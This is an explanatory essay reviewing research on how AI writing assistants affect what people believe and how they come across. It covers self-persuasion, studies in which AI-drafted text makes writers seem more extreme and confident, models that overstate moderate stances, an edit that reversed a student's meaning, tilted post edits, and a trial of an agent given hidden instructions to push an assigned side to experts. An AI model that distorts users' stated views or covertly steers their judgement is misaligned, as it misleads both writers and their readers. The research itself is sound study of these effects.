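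Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, usually by asking people to argue for a position they don't hold. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) described the evidence as mixed, but noted that most recent experiments had found that people accepted a position more readily, and for longer, after arguing for it than after hearing someone else do so. He then separated the effect of expecting to argue from the effect of arguing. In his main experiment, 50 students said whether they thought college education should be general or specialised. He told them they would write in support of an arbitrarily assigned side, then had them judge ten short arguments. Afterwards, he asked for their opinion again and ended the session before anyone had written an essay.

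Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected the rest, while those who expected to argue the opposite accepted about as many from each side. The second group's opinions also shifted. On a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favoured specialised education, students who had initially favoured general education averaged 10.2 if they expected to argue for specialisation and 6.9 if they expected to argue for their own side. Among students who had initially favoured specialisation, the gap was only about one point. The overall effect was still larger than chance would easily explain, and writing can't have caused it because the students hadn't written anything.

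Greenwald's result suggests a modest form of self-persuasion that fits co-writing fairly well. Someone looking for material reads an argument for what they can use, and that may be enough to make them consider it more fairly than they otherwise would. A writer with three sentences left to write is in a similar position when a suggestion appears. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Greenwald's students had to prepare for an assigned side, while co-writers can choose theirs.

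A recent experiment may count against self-persuasion, because hearing the other side's arguments apparently changed people's views more than producing them did. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans argued either for or against their own view on issues such as postal voting. Most debated OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which always took the other side, and the rest wrote an essay alone. People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the opposing side than people who had to argue for that side themselves.

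But Zhu and colleagues had to give the chatbot the side that the person wasn't arguing, so people who argued against their own view faced an articulate opponent defending it. The chatbot's arguments therefore countered any persuasive effect that people's own arguments had on them. About 17 percent of the people with this assignment failed to argue the side they had been given. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's arguments can persuade people, but much weaker evidence about what happens when someone builds on a sentence from an assistant that agrees with them.

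### Two findings that narrow the choice

Jakesch and colleagues found that posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. People who wrote with the critical assistant still began more positively than they ended, as the control group did, but they were more critical throughout. The researchers took this as a sign that new information didn't fully explain the shift, since good arguments should convince people gradually.

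That inference is weaker than it looks, because the pattern concerns the slant of the text, and the researchers asked for opinions only after the writing was over. The assistant began making suggestions at the first pause, so the writer may have simply accepted a slanted opening, as they would a default. A single good point could also change someone's mind at the start.

The people in the testing experiment who accepted no suggestions but whose opinions still shifted are more informative. A default can't explain their shift, because no suggested text entered their essays. The crudest form of self-perception, in which people infer their view from sentences they accepted, can't explain it either. New information and deference still could, since both require only reading the suggestions.

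Self-perception and self-persuasion could still have worked through what these people typed themselves, if the suggestions influenced it. But suggestions can also provoke rebuttals, as they did with Bhat's two objectors, and people who produce reasons against a position should persuade themselves that it is wrong. The non-accepters as a group moved towards the assistant's position, so either few of them were writing rebuttals or reading the arguments outweighed the effect of answering them. Comparing non-accepters who developed the suggested points with those who attacked them would be an easy way to learn more, although the writers would have chosen for themselves which to do.

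These explanations are compatible, and more than one is probably right. Suggestions bring to mind points that the writer would otherwise have missed, and using those points in one's own argument has a further effect that a list doesn't. It is still unclear whether that effect comes from seeing the words in one's own essay or from finding reasons for them.

### An experiment that would separate them

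An experiment could settle much of this by controlling what each person does with a suggestion. Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. Three groups would see the same prepared sentences in favour of closing a street, at the same pace, whatever they had typed. This would remove the main problem with the logs, where the writer's text influenced the suggestions. The first group would only read the sentences and then write about something else. The second would find them already in a draft letter, correct the spelling, and send it under their own names. The third would write down an example from their own life for each sentence, with no letter to send. The fourth, a control group, would see no arguments.

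If information is what matters, all three groups should move about equally far from the control group, and further when the arguments are new to them. If people infer their views from what they have signed, the second group should move most. Following Bem's reasoning, the researchers could also tell half of that group that the software doesn't let them delete the sentences. Those people would then have an outside reason for the words being there, so the extra movement should mostly disappear. If people are moved by their own reasons, the third group should shift most, and its shift should still be the largest several weeks later. To test for deference, the researchers could tell half of each group that the sentences came from an expert system and the other half that they came from an old phone keyboard.

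The third group would need some care, because a person who can't think of a street that did better without cars might conclude that there aren't any and end up less convinced than before.

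## Does the AI text people approve say what they think?

People who write with an assistant may approve text that doesn't express their view, even though they can refuse or change any sentence it offers. The resident could defend her letter to the council by saying that she read it, changed what she didn't like and signed it. But her approval shows only that nothing in the letter struck her as wrong, and a stranger who read it might still get a mistaken idea of what she thinks.

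### What writers approved and what readers saw

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested this with 1,501 adults who matched the UK population on age, gender and race. For each of three political propositions, such as whether COVID-19 vaccination should be mandatory, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers then gave either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote its own paragraph. Participants had to edit this paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then say which version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

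Participants edited the AI paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and the typical edited version was still about 96 percent the same as the original. They preferred the AI text in 63 percent of cases and their own in 16 percent. When they preferred the AI text, they said just over half the time that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Convenience may explain why they edited so rarely, but it can't easily explain why they preferred the AI text, since they had already written their own version.

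When the model received only the writer's rating and not the reasons the writer had listed, it had to make up reasons. Writers still preferred the result more than half the time and edited it less than 30 percent of the time.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved. The main comparison left out cases where writers had preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would probably never have sent the AI one. On 100-point scales, readers rated the same writers 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident when they used AI. They also rated the AI text 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. With AI, the writers seemed more hopeful, less angry and considerably better educated. All three models had similar effects. Across 20 such scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only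 a rating to work from and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph.

The average shift of 4.5 points would be hard to notice in a single letter, but the shift varied widely between writers. Those who sounded unusually unsure in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded very confident gained 2.6. Part of that gap is probably statistical, because when the ten or so readers of a paragraph happen to rate it unusually low, the next one would tend to get a more ordinary rating. Even so, hesitant writers seem to be the most misrepresented, if their hesitation was sincere.

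Writers found some of these changes more acceptable than others. When Röttger and colleagues asked them how acceptable it would be for AI to make their writing seem clearer, the average answer was 81 out of 100. The average was 35 for making their political stance seem more extreme.

Two further experiments tested whether the changes affected how readers responded. In the first, 802 readers could give up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author. They were told that the author would receive three times what they gave and could return some of it. Readers gave about 1.6 pence more to people who wrote AI-assisted paragraphs. In the second, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone.

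Both effects came mainly from cases where the AI had changed readers' impressions the most. Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that the distortion caused the effects. But their measure of distortion includes gains in clarity and informativeness, and AI made the most difference where the original was weakest. Readers may have trusted the writers more because the AI had replaced a poor paragraph with a good one.

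### Warnings, instructions and a different selection method

People who approve text that changes how they come across in ways they say they don't want may not notice the changes, or they may notice and prefer the better prose anyway. Röttger and colleagues tried to find out which by warning some of a new group of 669 writers before they edited and again before they chose a text. One warning mentioned unwelcome changes, such as seeming more extreme, another mentioned welcome ones, such as seeming clearer, and a third mentioned both. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited or which text they preferred.

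The researchers concluded that ignorance was unlikely to be the explanation. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a general warning, like those in the earlier co-writing experiments, still leaves writers to judge whether a particular paragraph is affected. With fewer than 200 writers in each group, the study could also have missed a small effect.

In the next experiment, Röttger and colleagues changed the assistant instead. They first added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining the problem and telling it to preserve the writer's stance. Without the addition, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. This effect was larger than in the main study because the model always worked from a list of reasons. With the addition, the effect was 6.2 points, and chance could explain the difference between the two.

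They then had the assistant produce several drafts and used software to pick one. Using the readers' ratings from the main study, they trained two reward models, which learn to predict human judgements. One predicted the stance readers would see in an AI paragraph. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict the stance readers would see in the writer's own paragraph. The software picked the draft whose predicted stance was closest to the one predicted for the writer's own paragraph, with a heavier penalty for sounding too extreme than for sounding too moderate. This reduced the effect by 54.6 percent, to 3.4 points.

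Writers preferred the resulting AI text to their own 48.8 percent of the time, down from 58.9 percent. The selection also removed about a quarter of the gains in apparent confidence and clarity, probably because readers who thought a writer was more extreme generally also found that writer more confident and clear. If a company adopted this method, its assistant would therefore represent users' stance more faithfully, but users would be less inclined to use it.

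### Misrepresented, or better expressed?

All these figures compare the AI text with the writer's own paragraph, which may not have stated the writer's view well. Suppose the resident is 80 percent in favour of closing her street, but her draft rambles and a reader would guess 60. If the AI version leads the reader to guess 80, it has changed the impression she gives and made it more accurate. The writers who said the AI text reflected their opinion better may have meant this.

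But the resident may be only 60 percent sure. She reads a fluent letter arguing for the closure, finds nothing false in it, and approves it without noticing that it sounds surer than she is. Some of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed kept suggestions because they found nothing false in them. Checking for false sentences won't catch a letter that is too strong overall, especially if all it mainly lacks is a "perhaps".

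One comparison supports the view that people let themselves be misrepresented. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to describe themselves on some of the same scales that readers used, including how confident they were in their opinions. Readers' ratings matched these self-descriptions less closely when the text was AI-assisted. This comparison is more informative than the one between paragraphs because it uses what writers said about themselves, but writers and readers may use the scales differently. If readers tend to give higher scores than writers for the same degree of confidence, text that makes writers seem more confident will look less accurate even when it isn't.

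The results of the selection method are also ambiguous. People who felt misrepresented should have welcomed text closer to their own stance, but they liked it less. That text also seemed less clear and less confident, so they may have liked it less for those reasons rather than because it was less extreme.

A third possibility is that the AI paragraph changed the writers' minds. They gave their ratings before they saw it, so it could misstate the view they started with and still correctly state the one they ended with. The earlier co-writing experiments make this plausible.

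In a better test, readers would predict something the writer knows but the text doesn't state. After reading the resident's draft or the AI version, they could guess whether she would still want the closure if the shops lost a tenth of their trade, or if the next street got the extra traffic. She would answer the same questions herself. If readers of the AI version predicted her answers more accurately, it would be hard to argue that the text misrepresented her. Asking her the questions before and after she saw the AI version, and again a week later, would show whether it had changed her mind.

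It would also help to ask writers how extreme the AI paragraph makes them sound, and compare their answers with what readers say. This would distinguish writers who knowingly accept sounding that extreme as a tradeoff from those who approve the text because they underestimate how extreme it sounds.

### Do opinions come out stronger or weaker?

The models in the main study date from mid-2025, but newer ones also tend to overstate moderate views. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested nine models without human participants. They gave each model a proposition and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked it to write an argument. A separate call to the same model then read the argument and picked the stance it expressed. With ordinary instructions, no model recovered the original stance more than 70 percent of the time across 112 propositions.

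OpenAI's GPT-5.4 almost always recovered the strong stances, but recovered plain "agree" and plain "disagree" only about one time in seven. Across the models, the most common error was that a moderate view came back as a strong one on the same side. Some of the errors may come from the reading step, which a model also did. A small comparison with human readers on one proposition suggested that both the writing and the reading contribute. Telling GPT-5.4 to check its work against the stance, and giving it more time to reason, raised its overall success from 59 to 78 percent, though overstated views were still the most common error.

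A different experiment seems to have found the opposite. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot as they liked. About half of those 55 used it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. That is a relative increase, so a share of 20 percent, for example, would have become about 34 percent.

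The data can't establish Abdulhai and colleagues' conclusion that these essays failed to convey what people actually thought. Participants were randomly given access to the chatbot but chose how much to use it, and people with no strong view on money may have been more willing to let it write. The questionnaires also didn't record participants' opinions on the question before they wrote. Heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as everyone else, so they apparently didn't see losing their voice as a reason to reject the text.

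The two patterns are probably compatible. The models in Röttger's and Liu's studies were given a stance, and they expressed it more strongly than the person or the instructions had. Someone who just passes on the essay question gives the model no stance, so a survey of both sides is a natural answer. If this is right, the resident would get a balanced letter if she asked about street closures in general, and a forceful one if she mentioned that she was slightly in favour. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving the same model the same question with and without a stance.

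### Edits that should have kept the meaning

AI can change what a text means even when a person writes it first and asks only for edits. Abdulhai and colleagues studied 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised themselves after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three recent models and compared the revisions using software that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in many different directions. The models' revisions changed it more, and all moved the essays in roughly the same direction.

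One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". A model told to revise the grammar wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, and that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The model dropped the "perhaps", reversed the comparison, and turned an objection into a plan for adoption. A student checking only for mistakes might not notice these changes.

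The claim that even light editing changes the meaning needs some qualification, though. The models that revised for grammar usually also had the expert's comments, which asked for changes to the content. By one of the study's measures, grammar edits changed the essays about three times as much with the comments as without them. The instruction for what the study calls minimal edits was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. People who ask only for grammar corrections can therefore expect much smaller changes than the study's main results suggest.

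The low stakes of these essays might also matter. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for more careful writers among the reviewers for a major AI conference, whose senior colleagues can see their names. They selected about 9,000 papers that had one review written by a person and one that detection software attributed entirely to AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI reviews averaged 4.43 and the human reviews 4.13. The AI reviews also commented on reproducibility more often and on clarity less often. Because both groups reviewed the same papers, the papers can't explain the difference. But the reviewers who broke the conference's rules by having AI write their reviews may have been in a hurry, or more generous to begin with. It is unclear how many would have given the same score after reading the paper properly.

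A tilt towards one side is harder for a single writer to detect. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the author's voice and meaning. They then used software to score how far each post favoured or opposed its subject. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), different models in the study pushed posts in similar directions, towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism and away from atheism and the death penalty.

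Clearer wording alone wouldn't produce this shift, because it would make supporters sound more supportive and opponents more opposed, and the two effects should roughly cancel out. With one of Google's small models, posts about feminism moved towards support on average whichever side their authors had taken, so the edits overstated supporters' views and understated opponents'. The main analysis also left out any edited post that had changed sides, on the grounds that its author would probably reject it, so it covered only changes that a writer might accept. However, no authors took part, and eight of the nine models were ones anyone can download, many of them small.

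How much small tilts matter depends on what happens after people post. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this with a standard formula in which each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions they see in other people's posts. In the simplest version, AI edits every post, keeping a share *m* of the author's position and replacing the rest with a fixed position of its own. If everyone has the same λ and people influence each other equally, the long-run shift in average opinion is the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)). With λ at 0.3 and *m* at 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.9. The effect grows because people absorb tilted posts and write new ones from their changed opinions, which AI then tilts again.

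In simulations on a real network of Twitter users, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. The model assumes that people always average what they read and never discount a post for sounding like AI, so the result suggests that the effects can build up but doesn't reliably predict by how much.

The company that runs the platform can also change which side the AI's text favors. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's Grok-powered "Explain this post" feature and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. More than half of Grok's claims about pro-life posts supported the post, compared with 35 percent for pro-choice posts. The imbalance was no longer statistically significant once they removed one instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. Authors approve every word of their posts, but other people still read them alongside a slanted explanation.

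### Signing text that doesn't feel like one's own

The writers in Röttger's study mostly accepted the AI text as a statement of their opinion. In the postcard experiments by Draxler and colleagues, many people signed text they didn't consider their own, which the researchers call the AI ghostwriter effect. In the first experiment, in July 2022, 30 people uploaded their cards to a website with a blank field for the author. When GPT-3 had generated the text, people mostly said it should belong to the AI, but only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author field, regardless of how much influence they had over the card.

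Seventeen of the 30 thought that people shouldn't have to label such text. One called the AI "just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". That would be a good reason if it were true, but many of these people had just indicated that the text wasn't really theirs. Others worried that friends would be offended to learn they hadn't bothered to write the card themselves, which is a reason to hide the AI's help but is unrelated to whose words they were.

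In the second experiment, 96 people each received two cards and were told that an AI wrote one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha wrote the other, though GPT-3 had generated both. This time they picked each card's author from a list that included the AI and Sasha. About 74 percent credited the AI for the card they thought it wrote, and 82 percent credited a human ghostwriter for the other. People felt slightly more ownership of the card they thought came from an AI, perhaps because a tool doesn't seem to have its own claim to the card.

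The correlation between how much people felt the text belonged to the AI and whether they credited the AI was only 0.24. So designs that strengthen the feeling of ownership, such as the ones Joshi and Vogel tested to get people to write longer prompts, wouldn't necessarily change whom people name as the author.

Nobody in these experiments had been on the trip or was sending the card to a real friend, and habits may have changed since 2022. The difference between the two experiments still suggests that many people leave the AI out because it doesn't occur to them to include it. If the council wanted to know how many of its letters came from an assistant, it would probably learn more from a tick box than from the signatures, although about a quarter of the people in the second experiment left the AI out even when offered the option to include it.

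## Can people tell later which ideas and reasons were theirs?

A tick box about AI help works only while the writer remembers what the AI contributed. If the council asked the resident a week later which arguments in her letter were her own, she would have to rely on source memory, the memory of where an idea or sentence came from. Source memory is separate from memory of the content, and usually worse. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) gives the example of someone who remembers enjoying a dish but also needs to remember which restaurant served it.

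### How people work out where an idea came from

The standard account is the source monitoring framework, which the psychologist Marcia Johnson and colleagues set out in 1993. According to this framework, people infer where a memory came from when they need to know, using whatever else they remember, rather than retrieving a stored label. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

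The main clue that an idea was a person's own is remembered mental effort. According to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, memories of things people thought up themselves typically contain more traces of thinking, and fewer sights and sounds, than memories of things from outside. The resident may remember struggling to describe the traffic noise and correctly infer that the complaint was hers. People also consider what is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* describes readers who decide they must have seen a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Similarly, the resident could reason that because she has always liked small shops, the argument about them must have been hers.

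Another clue is fluency, or how easily something comes to mind or reads. People can mistake this ease for a sign that they produced the thing themselves. Both effort and ease can suggest that an idea is one's own, because people remember the effort of producing it and feel the ease when they meet it again. Language models write fluently, so their text could be especially easy to mistake for one's own.

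These inferences are usually right, but they become unreliable when two sources produce similar material or when someone has thought a lot about someone else's idea. Both often happen at once in co-writing.

### Improving someone else's idea

Unconscious plagiarism is claiming another person's idea while believing it is one's own. In a typical experiment, people first produce ideas together. Later, they picture some of those ideas and think of ways to improve others. Finally, the researchers ask them to recall only the ideas they contributed.

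*When elaboration leads to appropriation* (2005) found that improving other people's ideas made participants much more likely to claim them as their own, while picturing the ideas did not. Paying people to avoid such mistakes didn't change the pattern. In experiments of this kind, improving an idea once has tripled the rate of false claims, and improving it twice has raised the rate as much as thirteenfold.

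In Stark's (2005) doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Idea Elaboration on Unconscious Plagiarism*, people who repeatedly improved others' ideas were much more likely to claim them later as their own. Familiarity doesn't explain this, because repeatedly picturing the ideas made them more familiar but didn't increase false claims. The effect also persists when researchers ask directly whose idea each one was, as Stark and colleagues did in a 2007 experiment summarised in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*.

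People probably claim ideas they have improved as their own because improving an idea feels much like inventing one and leaves similar traces in memory. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark tested another explanation, that the ideas have come to matter to people personally, and concluded that this wasn't the reason.

The resident improved the assistant's argument about the shops when she reworded it and added her memory of the bakery. A week later, she may accurately remember searching for the example and choosing the words, but she would have the same memories if she had thought of the argument herself.

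### The AI memory gap

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make this mistake with a chatbot. In the study, 184 people in the United States and Britain worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They produced five ideas for each problem, each in one to three keywords, and then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, covering all four combinations: for both the idea and its sentence, for only one of them, or for neither. When they used it, they had to paste in its text and could edit it only by deleting.

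About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each one they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, then answered the same question about the sentence. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the session would be about remembering their earlier ideas or solutions.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Said the idea was their own | Correct about the sentence |
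|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 62.3% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 20.7% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report that when people had an idea and wrote the sentence without AI, they correctly identified whose idea it was 92.4 percent of the time, which is odds of about 12 to 1. When the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, the odds were 95 percent lower, or about 0.6 to 1, which means about 38 percent of answers were correct. When the person had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence, the odds were 86 percent lower, which means almost two thirds of answers were correct.

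A success rate of 38 percent is worse than tossing a coin, so these people weren't just forgetting and guessing at random. They claimed 62 percent of the AI's ideas that they had written up themselves, but only 21 percent of those the AI had written up. They also credited the AI with 36 percent of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. If the four combinations of who had the idea and who wrote it up count equally, people claimed about 41 percent of the AI's ideas and credited the AI with about 22 percent of their own.

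When people made mistakes, they mostly claimed ideas that weren't theirs. Who wrote the sentence affected their answers about as much as who had the idea. Coming up with an idea raised the share of people who called it their own by 30 to 43 percentage points, and writing the sentence that expressed it raised that share by 28 to 42 points.

Part of this probably comes from the design of the test, which showed people the sentence but not the original keywords. More than half of the participants said they had used clues such as tone or grammar, and people who use a sentence's style to judge where its idea came from will tend to attribute the idea and the sentence to the same source. The resident might do better or worse if she tried to recall the argument months later without the letter in front of her.

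Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing. They estimated that people who recognised a solution remembered the source of the idea 39 percent of the time and the source of the sentence 62 percent of the time. When people had to guess, they more often credited ideas to themselves (57 percent) and sentences to the AI (60 percent).

People were also overconfident. They overestimated their scores by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences. The gap was much larger for the AI's ideas that people had written up themselves. Most answers in those cases were wrong, yet average confidence was 80 out of 100, only slightly below the 85 for work done without AI. When the idea and the sentence came from different sources, confidence was almost useless for telling right answers about the idea from wrong ones.

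Some of the answers scored as mistakes may have been partly right. A participant could have typed their own idea into the chatbot and pasted back its version, and the researchers would still have counted "on my own" as a mistake. The experiment also had no human partner for comparison, so it doesn't show that people confuse their own ideas with an AI's more often than with a colleague's. The researchers avoided emotive or opinionated topics, and people may keep better track of arguments about something they care about, such as their own street.

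### Defending a choice one didn't make

People can also be wrong about their reasons. The most vivid evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness, which is when people fail to notice that they got something other than what they chose.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. People noticed only 13 percent of the 354 switches at once, and no more than 26 percent when the researchers included people who said later that they had noticed something.

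Most people explained the choice they hadn't made. Judges who didn't know which explanations followed a switch rated both kinds equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some explanations cited features that only the substituted face had, so they couldn't have been the original reasons. Others still fitted the original face, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. These people seem to have remembered their real reason without noticing that it no longer applied.

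The same thing can happen with text from a language model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain why. On 200 occasions, the next page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one, and people objected only 9 percent of the time. But not everyone who stayed silent was fooled, since nine people who hadn't objected to any switch described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

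Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, ran a computer version of the face experiment with 37 students to test whether people miss the switches because they haven't looked closely at the options. The students noticed 63 percent of the switches, far more than in the original, perhaps because an on-screen button let them say they preferred the other face. In a later test, they recognised faces from the switched rounds as well as any others, so they had taken those faces in.

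Participants remembered their choices less accurately after switches they had missed. Asked whether a face was the one they had originally chosen, they were right 44 percent of the time, no better than chance, compared with 78 percent after ordinary rounds. Pärnamets and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Henkel and Mather, who misled people about which of two options they had chosen a week before. People then attributed more good features to the option they wrongly believed they had chosen, reconstructing their reasons to fit that belief.

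### Do people come to hold the switched answer?

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to a survey during a Swedish election campaign. People detected no more than 22 percent of the changes, even though political opinions should be harder to switch than preferences between strangers' faces.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the opinions themselves changed. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people, participants marked their agreement with 12 policy proposals on a tablet. The software then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale, and participants went over those two and two unchanged answers with an experimenter. Half only had to read out their position, while the rest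 also had to explain it. Everyone could correct an answer, and people corrected about half of the moved ones.

A week after accepting a switched answer, people took the opposite side from their original answer 41 percent of the time in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second. For answers the software hadn't changed, they did so 12 and 17 percent of the time. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people mostly accepted switches on questions where they had been less sure to begin with.

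A fairer estimate includes the switches people corrected, because the answers the software changed were selected at random. By that measure, opinions moved by 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes. A week later, they were still about 5 to 7 points from where they would otherwise have been. The average change was small, but it lasted a long time given that people spent only a few minutes with the false record.

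Among people who accepted a switched answer, those who had to explain it had moved about 20 points after a week, compared with about 10 for those who only read it out. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that making up reasons strengthens the change, which would support the idea that co-writers persuade themselves when they elaborate on a suggestion. But those figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. People who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the switches, so the ones who still accepted them may have been the least committed. Across all switched answers, the explainers initially moved only about 3 points further, which could be chance. Those who talked for longer about an answer they had accepted also didn't change their minds more.

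The effects also vary by country. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a similar study in Argentina and, unlike the Swedish study, found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were less confident about switched answers even when they hadn't noticed the switch, which suggests that they kept some part of their original opinion.

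### How close is this to accepting a suggestion?

Switching people's answers deceives them in a way that ordinary co-writing does not. The resident knew that the assistant had written the sentence about the shops, and she decided to keep it. Strandberg's participants saw a false record of their own opinions. Many had a considered view that the record contradicted, whereas the resident hadn't made up her mind. Choice blindness is therefore poor evidence that she didn't know what she was accepting.

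The two situations become more alike with time. Suppose the council invites her to speak a month later. She rereads the letter, sees the argument about the shops above her signature, and takes it for her own, as most of Zindulka's participants did with AI ideas they had written up. If a councillor asks why she supports the closure, she may sincerely but wrongly say that the thought came to her outside the bakery. She might also believe that she had always wanted the street closed, as some people in the social media experiment seem to have misremembered their earlier opinions. Unlike in choice blindness, she did once accept the argument, so she is mistaken about where it came from, not about whether she agreed with it.

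AI editing that reverses the writer's meaning is a closer match to Strandberg's study. In the example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a model turned a student's objection to self-driving cars into a plan for adopting them. A student who read that version as their own opinion and defended it in class would be doing almost exactly what Strandberg's participants did.

Forgetting where an argument came from does little harm if the argument is good, but matters more if it later turns out to be bad. If the resident reads that her assistant tends to exaggerate the benefits of closing streets, she has to remember which points came from it in order to discount them. She could also give an argument too much weight when a neighbour makes it too, because they will seem to have thought of it independently even if both got it from an assistant. Similarly, a colleague who hears an expert repeat an AI agent's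 reasons may take them for a second opinion.

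## Do experts keep their own judgement when an AI agent takes a side?

Most people in the writing experiments had no special knowledge of their subject, and nobody was going to act on what they wrote. Professionals working in their own field might be harder to sway, since they know the usual arguments and expect to defend their choices. But they also hand over more of the work, because an agent does the analysis and also suggests what to say about it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert still decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

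*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of that assumption. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused a change, analysed a dataset with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and made a policy recommendation. A hidden coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour on four analytical choices and on the recommendation itself.

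Research on AI advice mostly counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice, which requires a correct answer. Herdagdelen and colleagues chose decisions that have none. A competent analyst might have picked either option, so no single choice could show that an analyst had deferred to the agent. But a coin flip decided which option the agent backed, so analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. Agreement above that rate across the whole group indicates deference.

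### The analysts and their task

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial, the researchers recruited 61 analysts. Fifty used the agent, and 11 chose to work without it. The 50 had all passed a test on causal inference, and 90 percent rated themselves proficient or expert. But KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, notes that almost a third had at most two years' experience as analysts, and that they knew the methods but were new to farming.

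The analysts' client was a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service, which about 40 percent of its members had joined. The board had to decide whether to subsidise the service and roll it out or to end it, and analysts could also recommend a one-year trial. The board wanted productivity to rise by roughly 3 to 4 percent, but didn't say how to measure it.

Each agent had hidden instructions to treat its assigned side as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached the relevant point, and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was also instructed not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

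### How four choices can decide a recommendation

新智元 reports that each of the four choices could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough for it to cross the board's threshold. Turner (2026) names the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

The analysts had to measure productivity as either crop yield per hectare or crop yield per dollar of operating cost. Suppose the service persuades farmers to use more fertiliser, which raises their yields by 6 percent and their costs by 4 percent. The service passes on yield per hectare, which rises 6 percent, but fails on yield per dollar, which rises only about 2 percent. A cooperative short of land would care more about the first measure, and one short of cash about the second.

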